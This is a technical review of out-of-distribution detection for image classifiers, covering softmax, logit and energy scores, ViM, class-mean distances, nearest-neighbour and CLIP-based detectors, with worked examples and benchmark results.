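# Out-of-distribution detection with class representations in a network's feature space

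## The task, the feature space and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Pictures from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A good classifier is usually right on new ID pictures, but it also assigns one of its classes to any other input, often with high probability. A detector is meant to flag these other inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer.

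One family of detectors uses the vector that a classifier computes from an input just before its final output. Vectors from the same known class tend to lie close together. These detectors keep a representation of each class, in the simplest case an average vector, and measure how well a new input's vector fits any of these representations. The measure may be a distance, a Gaussian probability density, or an energy function taken from models of associative memory.

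### Why every input receives an answer

A classifier ends in one raw output per class, called a logit. Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, so it assigns every input to a known class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attributed the problem to this closed design. In their experiments, rejecting inputs whose largest probability fell below a cut-off helped somewhat, but the network spread its probability thinly over all classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Adding an "other" class to the training data does not solve the problem either, because nobody can collect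 examples of everything the classifier might encounter.

An OOD detector gives each input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. The system accepts the input if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. The detector does not change the classifier's predictions on accepted inputs. The response to a rejection depends on the application. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, mention calling in a human, moving to a safe state, or declining to predict. Throughout, a higher score means a more familiar input. Some papers use the opposite convention, and negating their scores converts them to this one.

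Papers differ on what "out of distribution" (OOD) means. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as OOD when its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small ε. For image classification, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an image as OOD if its true class is not among the known ones. These definitions can conflict when a cartoon of a dog is shown to a classifier whose training images of dogs were all photographs. The cartoon's density may be very low, but "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call a change of style with unchanged labels a covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes a semantic shift. The standard benchmarks test for semantic shift, so they count rejecting the cartoon as an error.

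By the label definition, OOD detection is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label the known classes correctly and pick out the rest. Salehi and colleagues|

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) finds that open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differ mainly in their test protocols. Open-set papers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD papers take the unknowns from other datasets.

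### The encoder, the linear layer and the class mean

It helps to cut the classifier in two. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input x into a feature vector h. A final linear layer then computes all the logits at once:

z = Wh + b

Each row wₖ of the matrix W holds the weights of one class, so zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where bₖ is a constant called the bias. Researchers also call h the penultimate or pre-logit feature. It has 768 numbers in the image model ViT-B and 1,024 in SwinV2-B.

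The logits are a function of h, so they contain no information about the input that h lacks, and they may lose some of what h contains. Two feature vectors that differ only in a direction that W maps to zero have identical logits, and a network that maps several hundred features to ten logits has many such directions. A detector that uses h can therefore pick up anomalies that are absent from the logits.

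A feature-based detector cannot detect differences that the encoder does not represent, and training rewards the encoder only for separating the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the whole approach on this basis in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. For example, a cat-dog classifier may place an airplane firmly among the cats if it shares with cats the features that distinguish them from dogs. They argue that a feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are atypical, not whether the input came from another distribution. Such detectors can still be useful, but their success depends on what the encoder happened to learn.

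The simplest representation of a class is its mean. For class k with Nₖ training examples, it is

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ hᵢ

where the sum runs over the feature vectors of those examples. Computing it takes one pass through the training data. Bendale and Boult already used one mean vector per class in 2015, though they averaged the activations that feed the softmax, and only over training images that the network had classified correctly.

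A post-hoc detector uses the trained network without changing it. The class means above are post-hoc because computing them requires training data but no further training. Other detectors require a change to the training, such as a different loss function, and some also train on outlier images that stand in for unknown inputs. According to Müller and Hein, practitioners mostly choose post-hoc methods because the best classifiers start from pretraining on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users could repeat that training with a modified loss. However, Hofmann and colleagues point out that a post-hoc detector depends heavily on the network it is given.

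### FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99% of inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Most papers use two other measures.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Suppose a detector gives these scores, invented for the purpose:

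- twenty ID images: one scores 2, one scores 5, and the other eighteen score 8 or more
- five OOD images: 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7

Accepting 95% of the ID images means accepting nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold at 5. Two of the five OOD images, with scores 6 and 7, also pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of an ID and an OOD image. The eighteen high-scoring ID images outscore the OOD image in all 90 of their pairs, the ID image with score 5 does so in three of its five, and the ID image with score 2 does so in one of its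 five, so AUROC is 94%.

A detector can thus have a very good AUROC and a mediocre FPR95. Real detectors show the same gap. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a plain detector, the largest softmax probability, on a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Against cropped images from another collection, it reached an AUROC of 95.3% and an FPR95 of 34.7%. FPR95 is also more sensitive to a single image's score. In the earlier example, if the ID image with score 5 had scored 8 instead, the threshold would rise to 8 and FPR95 would drop from 40% to zero, while AUROC would rise only from 94% to 96%.

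Readers who compare tables need to check which class each paper treats as positive. Liang and colleagues use ID inputs, as does the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. The false positive rate in Zhang and colleagues' tables is therefore the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With the invented scores, the detector has to catch all five OOD images to reach at least 95%, and it then rejects two of the twenty ID images, so the rate is 10% instead of the 40% given by the definition above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

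Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, although this strongly affects what fraction of rejections are correct in use. If a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, it rejects 60 of the OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs, so only about one rejection in nine is correct. The threshold is set to reject 5% of ID inputs, and developers normally choose it using held-out ID data because they do not know which OOD inputs the detector will receive.

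### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the OpenOOD protocol

Near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes, are much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from them. In an extreme near-OOD case, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of the cats, and a detector based on the distance to the class means reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

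Three datasets usually serve as the known data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. For each of them OpenOOD, a public benchmark with shared code, fixes the unfamiliar test sets. Version 1.5 pairs them as follows:

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
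| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, Places365 scenes, and iNaturalist photographs of living things. SSB-hard takes 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its makers inspected every image by eye to make sure that it showed no ImageNet class (*In or Out?*, 2023), a precaution that some older test sets lacked.

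"Near" and "far" are defined differently across the rows. For the two CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by content, with pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes made sorting by content too ambiguous, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed. Near-OOD is therefore harder by construction on ImageNet, but not necessarily on CIFAR. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the largest softmax probability has a slightly lower AUROC on the far group (77.8%) than on the near group (80.3%). Labels have also changed between OpenOOD versions. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by Valdenegro-Toro (2026) follow the first release and list iNaturalist as near-OOD for ImageNet, whereas version 1.5 lists it as far.

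Many detectors have adjustable settings, which early researchers often chose using images from the same datasets on which they reported results. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset for tuning. OpenOOD v1.5 instead supplies separate validation images for tuning, whose classes do not occur in the OOD test sets. It averages AUROC over the datasets in each group and, except on ImageNet-1K, over three training runs.

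OpenOOD is still the common benchmark. Kim and Yoon (2026) follow version 1.5 in *MahaVar*. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) use the benchmark's code in *One Model, Many Behaviors* to run 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet models. They add an "extreme" group of images from MNIST and the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, and a group of synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures.

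### A two-class example

A two-dimensional feature space is enough to show how the scores behave. In this example, a classifier has two classes, A and B, with means (4, 0) and (0, 4). The weights are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, and both biases are zero, so the logits equal the two coordinates of h.

Three queries arrive:

- P = (4, 0.5) lies close to the mean of class A and is a typical member of it.
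- Q = (1, 1) is weak and ambiguous. It lies equally far from both means, its two logits are equal, and the classifier can only break the tie arbitrarily.
- R = (9, 1) points almost exactly towards A but lies far beyond it, at more than twice the distance from the origin.

P is in-distribution and Q and R are OOD by stipulation, since coordinates alone cannot show where an input came from. A good score should rank P above both Q and R. This is difficult because Q has too little evidence for any class, while R has more evidence for class A than a typical member of that class does.

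## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the logits or the softmax probabilities and store nothing about the classes beyond the trained weights. Researchers use these detectors as baselines for feature-based scores, some of which build on them.

### Maximum softmax probability

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline score:

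S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

The absolute value of the predicted class's probability is a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its predicted class a probability of 91% on average when the input was random noise. The probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because a detector only has to rank inputs correctly and the digits usually received an even higher probability.

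The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the largest softmax probability doesn't reflect their overall level. For example, the logits (1, 0) and (11, 10) both give a largest probability of 0.73.

### Maximum logit and logit energy

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed to a further weakness, which appears when many classes resemble one another. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives two similar breeds a logit of 10 each and every other class far less. The largest probability is then about 0.5, although the image plainly shows a known kind of animal. They proposed using the maximum logit instead:

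S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

This is still 10 for the dog. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the change raised the mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the gain was only 0.14 percentage points.

The maximum logit keeps the level of the logits but ignores all of them except one. Logit energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a detector, combines them all:

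E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

The energy score takes its name from energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely data. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the score is −E(x). When the temperature T is 1, the score is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K for K classes, or about 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The temperature controls how much the smaller logits matter. As T approaches zero, the score approaches the maximum logit. As T grows, it approaches the average logit plus a term that is the same for every input. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that high values made ID and OOD images harder to tell apart, so they recommend T = 1. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD images,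 but ID images tend to have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere, which may explain why high temperatures work less well. The paper proposes LogitGap, a score equal to the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

A short identity connects the softmax score to the other two:

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ zₖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number. Their largest probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores rank this pair correctly, so the example shows only that the gap is wider with energy. Averages over six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, are better evidence. Energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to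 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low energy on familiar inputs. Standard training minimizes −log p for the correct class, which pushes that class's logit up and the others down. If the correct class is already the most probable, a small training step on the logits does not raise the energy and usually lowers it. But the loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its loss. The loss therefore does not determine the absolute level of the energy, which the score relies on. The loss also involves no OOD images. Even under a Gaussian model of the classes, the energy supplies only part of a log density.

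For the running example, with T = 1, the scores are:

| Query | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (typical of A) | 4, 0.5 | 0.971 | 4 | 4.03 |
| Q (weak, ambiguous) | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 |
| R (far beyond A) | 9, 1 | 0.9997 | 9 | 9.00 |

All three scores correctly rank Q below P, but they also rank R as the most familiar. Both of R's logits are larger than P's, so any score that rises with every logit is higher for R. The softmax score is also higher for R, because R's logits differ by 8 and P's by only 3.5. These scores work in practice to the extent that unfamiliar images produce weak logits, as Q does, but inputs like R are possible in real networks. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can produce arbitrarily high softmax confidence far from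 the training data.

### Later changes to the scores

*GEN* (2023) returned to the softmax probabilities but used more of them than the largest. Its score is a negated generalized entropy:

S(x) = −Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

The sum includes only the M largest probabilities, and γ lies between 0 and 1. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a software tutorial, recommends γ = 0.1 and explains that dropping the smallest probabilities makes the score less sensitive to small variations. A low γ magnifies differences among minor classes. Raised to the power 0.1, probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million become 0.50 and 0.25, so both still contribute to the score. The score is −1.40 for P, −1.74 for Q and −0.90 for R, so their order is unchanged. Like every function of the softmax probabilities, GEN does not depend on the overall level of the logits.

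*ReAct* (2021) replaces every entry of the feature vector h above a threshold c with c, then recomputes the logits and applies a score such as energy. The threshold is a percentile, such as the 90th, of the feature values on ID data. Clipping limits the effect of a few abnormally large features, which can otherwise give an unfamiliar input a high logit.

R is an input of this sort. Clipping at c = 4 turns it into (4, 1) and reduces its energy score from 9.00 to 4.05, just above P's 4.03. No choice of c can bring R's score below P's, because both of R's coordinates are larger than P's and clipping never reverses that order.

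The benefit of clipping depends heavily on the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, tested it on several ImageNet classifiers. Clipping raised energy's average AUROC from 78.5% to 84.5% on one convolutional network, BiT, but lowered it from 76.4% to 49.1%, about chance, on another, RepVGG. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, clip during training instead, capping each product of a weight and a feature so that the network has to learn to spread its evidence over more of these products. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, energy's AUROC was 91.6% after this training, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training and 87.1% when ReAct was added afterwards.

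Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, note that a trained classifier may give some classes systematically larger logits than others. To correct for this, they average each class's logit over held-out ID images and subtract these averages from a new input's logits before computing the energy. Suppose the averages are 3 for class A and 1 for class B. Plain energy gives inputs with logits (4, 0) and (0, 4) the same score, 4.02. Subtracting the averages changes the scores to 1.13 and 3.00, because a logit of 4 is further above the average for B than for A.

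In the running example, the classes are equally common, so both average logits are 2. Centering therefore lowers every energy score by 2, which doesn't change the ranking. Gursoy and Mansard used centered energy as one of three signals in a combined detector, so that detector's results do not measure the benefit of centering alone.

### Changes that the logits cannot register

These adjustments do not restore information that the final layer removes. If W maps a change in h to zero, every score computed from the logits stays the same, however large the change. ReAct is a partial exception, because such a change may carry a feature past the clipping threshold. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for logit energy in *FEVER-OOD*. The directions that W maps to zero form its null space, whose dimension is the number of features minus the rank of W. A ResNet-50,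 a common convolutional network, has 2,048 features. The number of independent directions that have no effect on the logits is therefore at least 2,038 with ten classes and at least 1,048 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

ViT-B has only 768 features, so with 1,000 classes its null space may contain only the zero vector. Energy can still barely change when h moves in some directions. For changes to h of a given length that are orthogonal to the null space, the smallest effect on the logits is that length times the smallest nonzero singular value of W. Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose training with a penalty that keeps this value large. They also insert an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features. This layer shrinks the null space only relative to the reduced features. In the original feature space, the null space of the two linear layers together still has a dimension of at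 least the number of features minus the number of classes, so any benefit must come from how the new layer changes training.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, extend the argument from directions that W ignores completely to directions that it nearly ignores. They study classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Such training gives the network little reason to represent what all the images have in common, since this does not help to separate the classes. Most of the variation in the features then lies in a small "class subspace". Their bound on the softmax and energy scores rests on three assumptions:

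- The part of h outside the class subspace is small. Its typical length is at most τ for ID inputs and τ′ for OOD inputs.
- Inside the class subspace, ID and OOD features differ by at most ε.
- The final layer responds weakly to the outside part. A change of length r there moves the logits by at most ηr, where η is small.

The proof splits the difference between an ID and an OOD feature vector into its two parts. The inside part changes the logits by at most ‖W‖ε, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The outside part changes them by at most η(τ + τ′). Energy can change by no more than the length of the change in the logits, because its gradient is, up to sign, the vector of softmax probabilities, whose length is at most 1. For energy this gives

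distance between ID and OOD scores ≤ ‖W‖ε + η(τ + τ′)

This distance is the average amount the ID scores must move to match the distribution of the OOD scores. The published bound has a single τ instead of the sum, though the proof produces both terms. The softmax score has a similar bound with a larger constant.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, which already supposes that unfamiliar inputs look familiar wherever the classifier is sensitive. A small distance also does not guarantee poor detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the ID scores lie very close together, a tiny shift can separate the OOD scores from them. Yang and colleagues describe the bound as a diagnostic and do not claim that it is tight.

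Their measurements suggest that the outside part is small but informative. They trained ordinary classifiers on five splits of each of eight datasets, and in 38 of the 40 cases the outside part was larger on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. A score computed directly from this part, before W suppresses it, could therefore detect OOD inputs that logit-based scores fail to detect.

### ViM: adding a logit for the residual

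Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), proposed by Wang and colleagues in 2022, is such a score. It first moves the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear from the logit formula, then finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the D directions along which the training features have the largest mean squared size. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others. The part of h outside this subspace is the residual r.

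ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an additional, "virtual" class:

z₀ = α‖r‖

The constant α is the average maximum logit on the training data divided by the average length of the residual. It puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones, since the softmax would otherwise let the larger quantity drown out the smaller. The softmax probability of the virtual class measures how unfamiliar the input is. Ranking inputs by this probability, from low to high, is equivalent to ranking them from high to low by

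S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − α‖r‖

ViM is thus the energy score minus a penalty for features that leave the principal subspace. The sum uses only the original classes.

Suppose the running example has a third feature with zero weight for both classes. Its size averages 0.5 on the training data, where the maximum logit averages 4, so α = 8. A typical input (4, 0.5, 0.5) and an odd one (4, 0.5, 2) both have an energy score of 4.03, but their ViM scores are 0.03 and −11.97.

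ViM's two terms, the residual and the energy, catch different inputs. On BiT, the residual alone reached an AUROC of 97.7% against texture images, compared with 81.1% for energy. Energy did better against iNaturalist's photographs of living things, with 84.5% compared with 76.8% for the residual. ViM beat both terms on both datasets, but two other detectors beat it on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues link this weaker result to the iNaturalist images' residuals, which were the shortest among their four OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit with ResNet-50. ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.8% and energy 81.7% against images of a different kind from the training data, but the two were almost equal against held-out classes of the same kind, at 73.7% and 72.9%.

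ViM also fails to detect some changes that leave the logits unchanged. The principal subspace depends on how the training features vary, not on W, so it can contain directions that W maps to zero. A change along one of these directions affects neither the logits nor the residual. ViM does not correct the ranking of R either. If R's third coordinate is a typical 0.5, its ViM score is 5.00, still well above P's 0.03. The residual penalizes departures from the principal subspace, but R lies too far out within that subspace, and ViM does not compare R's position with that of the other members of class A.

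## Building a representation of each class

A detector can flag R as far outside class A only if it stores some record of where that class's members lie. The designer decides which layer supplies the vectors, whether to scale them to the same length, and how many to store per class. The simplest design uses the feature vector h unscaled and stores one mean per class.

### Distance and angle to the nearest class mean

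A detector can compare a new vector with the class means by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

distance score: S(x) = −minₖ ‖h − μₖ‖²

cosine score: S(x) = maxₖ (h·μₖ) / (‖h‖ ‖μₖ‖)

In the running example, the nearest class means give these values:

| Query | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| P (typical of A) | 0.25 | 0.992 |
| Q (weak, ambiguous) | 10 | 0.707 |
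| R (far beyond A) | 26 | 0.994 |

Distance ranks P above both Q and R, which none of the logit-based scores achieved. Cosine ranks Q last but puts R slightly above P. R points 6.3° away from the mean of class A and P points 7.1° away, so R is the better match by direction alone. R is unusual only in its length, which is 9.06 compared with 4 for the mean, and the cosine formula divides by length. The squared distance keeps it:

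‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖μ‖² − 2 h·μ

For R this is 82 + 16 − 72 = 26. If both vectors have length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 minus twice the cosine, so distance and cosine rank inputs identically, as *OODD* (2025) points out.

The inner product h·μₖ can serve as a score without division by length. Its largest value is 16 for P, 4 for Q and 36 for R, so longer feature vectors tend to score higher. In this example, that value is four times the maximum logit. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes this score as an approximation to the modern Hopfield energy, which comes from models of associative memory.

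With a single threshold for all classes, the distance score accepts everything within a fixed radius of a class mean, which suits round classes of equal width. The cosine score accepts a cone of the same angle around each mean. Neither region suits a class whose features vary much more in some directions than in others. Roady, Hayes and colleagues note in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) that Euclidean distance often fails in feature spaces with many dimensions and many classes.

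Both measures still help distinguish ID from OOD inputs. For a network with ordinary training, *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an average distance to the class mean of 2.31 for ID inputs and 3.08 for OOD inputs. The average cosine was 0.94 for ID inputs and 0.81 for OOD inputs. These averages do not show how much the two groups overlap. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the cosine with a typical ID feature as a post-hoc score and reports better results than earlier post-hoc detectors on several benchmarks.

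A cosine score fails on inputs like R, but such inputs may be uncommon. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images on an ImageNet network. In this respect, the OOD images were more like Q than R.

Some detectors use class means without a threshold. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accepts an animal photograph if the nearest class mean and a trained classifier agree on the species. This rule would accept R however far it lies from class A, because both methods assign it to that class.

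### Several vectors per class

A single mean can represent a class badly. Suppose half the members of class A lie near (4, 2) and the other half near (4, −2). Their mean is (4, 0), although no member lies there. A query at (4, 0) gets the best possible distance score, while a typical member at (4, 2) has a squared distance of 4. Storing one prototype for each group reverses this ranking, but it doubles the memory and requires choosing the number of groups.

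Clustering algorithms can find groups without class labels. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents TAPUDD, a detector that uses a mixture of Gaussians to divide the training features into clusters. It then measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, which accounts for the cluster's spread in each direction. In the paper's experiments, the simpler k-means algorithm produced round clusters and did poorly on OOD inputs close to a cluster.

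The more flexible shapes need far more memory. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix that describes one cluster's spread has about 4.2 million entries, roughly twice as many as the means of all 1,000 ImageNet classes combined.

The Gaussian clusters worked badly on synthetic data for some numbers of clusters, so Dua and colleagues averaged the scores over twelve cluster counts between 1 and 32. The method needs no class labels, so it also applies to networks that predict a quantity such as age. Labels made almost no difference in one test, where the network predicted a patient's sex from an X-ray and the detector had to recognize images with altered brightness. Averaged over brightness levels, AUROC was 82.0% with unlabelled clusters and 82.1% with class means, both using Mahalanobis distance. Scoring images by the largest softmax probability gave 67.8%.

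### Keeping every training example

A detector can also store every training example as its own prototype. Sun and colleagues did this with a k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, and sorts the training vectors by their distance from the new one. The score is minus the distance to the k-th:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The formula does not use class labels. It amounts to a density estimate, since a small distance to the k-th neighbour means that many training examples lie close by. With N training examples, the estimated density is (k − 1)/N divided by the volume of the ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour. The method does not assume that classes are round or Gaussian, but it needs enough examples to cover their actual shape.

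Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k, which was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class, so the 1,000th neighbour may lie on the far side of the nearest class. At that setting, the score measures an input's surroundings at the scale of a whole class.

Storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per feature, compared with 8 megabytes for the class means. On ImageNet, a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced to 10, worked about as well as the full set, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7%.

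Scaling feature vectors to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points on an ImageNet network. This helps because distances between long vectors are large even when their directions are similar. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 20° are 3.5 apart, while two vectors of length 2 at a right angle are only 2.8 apart. Without scaling, a short OOD vector can therefore lie closer to some short training vector than a typical ID vector lies to its neighbours. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths vary strongly within and between classes, and they also normalize features before fitting Gaussians.

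After scaling, the KNN score, like the cosine, does not depend on R's length. Clipping large features beforehand, as ReAct does, can help because it changes a vector's direction as well as its length. Clipping at 4 lowers R's cosine with the mean of class A to 0.970, below P's 0.992, although it could not bring R's energy score below P's. Sun and colleagues tried clipping with KNN on an ImageNet network whose features were trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together. Average FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

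With ordinary training, KNN's advantage over logit energy depends on the known data and on the measure:

| Known data | Detector | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Logit energy | 38.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | KNN | 29.2% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | Logit energy | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | KNN | 54.7% | 84.4% |

KNN had a lower overall FPR95 than energy on ImageNet only because it accepted fewer texture images (10.9%, compared with 53.7% for energy). Energy had the lower FPR95 on the other three test sets, which contain scenes, plants and animals.

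High-dimensional spaces pose a further problem for nearest neighbours, because the nearest and farthest of many random points are almost equally distant. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give an example with 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of them needs sides 99.6% as long as the whole. They also bound the error that KNN makes in estimating the density gap between ID and OOD regions. For m features, the bound grows with

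(k/N)^(1/m) + 1/√k

With 2,048 features, the first term is close to 1 for any realistic number of images, so the bound guarantees little. KNN works much better than the bound suggests, probably because real features are far from evenly spread. Ghosal and colleagues trained a network to base each class's logit on a small subset of the features. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, this reduced KNN's average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%.

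### The choice of layer

All these representations can use vectors from any layer of the network. Most methods use the penultimate layer, since later layers tend to contain less information. For example, contrastive training adds a small "projection head" after the penultimate layer, which reduced 2,048 features to 128 in Sun and colleagues' network. KNN did better with the penultimate features than with the projection head's output on every test set.

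Earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed an energy score from each layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The best hidden layer reached an AUROC of 90.3% on near-OOD images and 96.0% on far-OOD images, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the logits. But they needed the OOD images to identify that layer, and for some layers they had to reverse the sign of the score. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network, while early layers were good at detecting corruptions such as blur and noise.

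Without access to OOD images, Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all layers into one vector and applied KNN to it. This gave 85.1% and 89.0%, lower than the logits alone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared single layers in a range of image models and found that the final layer was best in most of them. The hidden layers thus contain useful information, but nobody can reliably pick the right one in advance.

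Some detectors use several layers instead of choosing one. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) stores a prototype of every class at each selected layer, which multiplies the number of stored vectors by the number of layers. At each layer, it finds the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and the prototypes, then takes a weighted average of these values across layers.

### Class vectors from text

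A class representation can come from text instead of images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to place each image's vector close to its caption's vector. To represent class k, a user inserts the class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" and stores the resulting text vector tₖ. This requires no training images of the known classes. An image is then "out-of-distribution" if its class is not on the user's list, even though CLIP may well have seen that class during its own training.

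In 2022, Ming, Cai and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which has become the standard baseline for such detectors. Let sₖ be the cosine between the image vector and tₖ. The score is

S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is a temperature, normally 1. This is the largest softmax probability with cosines in place of logits. For ordinary classifiers, the softmax loses useful information about the level of the logits, but here it helps. CLIP's cosines lie in a narrow range, typically around 0.3 for a matching caption and 0.1 for others. For K classes and such small differences,

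log S(x) ≈ maxₖ sₖ − (average of all sⱼ) − log K

when T = 1. MCM therefore measures how far the best match exceeds the average match, much as LogitGap does with logits. Suppose one image has a best cosine of 0.27 and an average of 0.16, and another has 0.26 and 0.10. The maximum cosine favours the first image and MCM the second, which stands out more clearly as a member of one class. With ImageNet's classes, average FPR95 was 42.7% for MCM and 69.1% for the maximum cosine alone.

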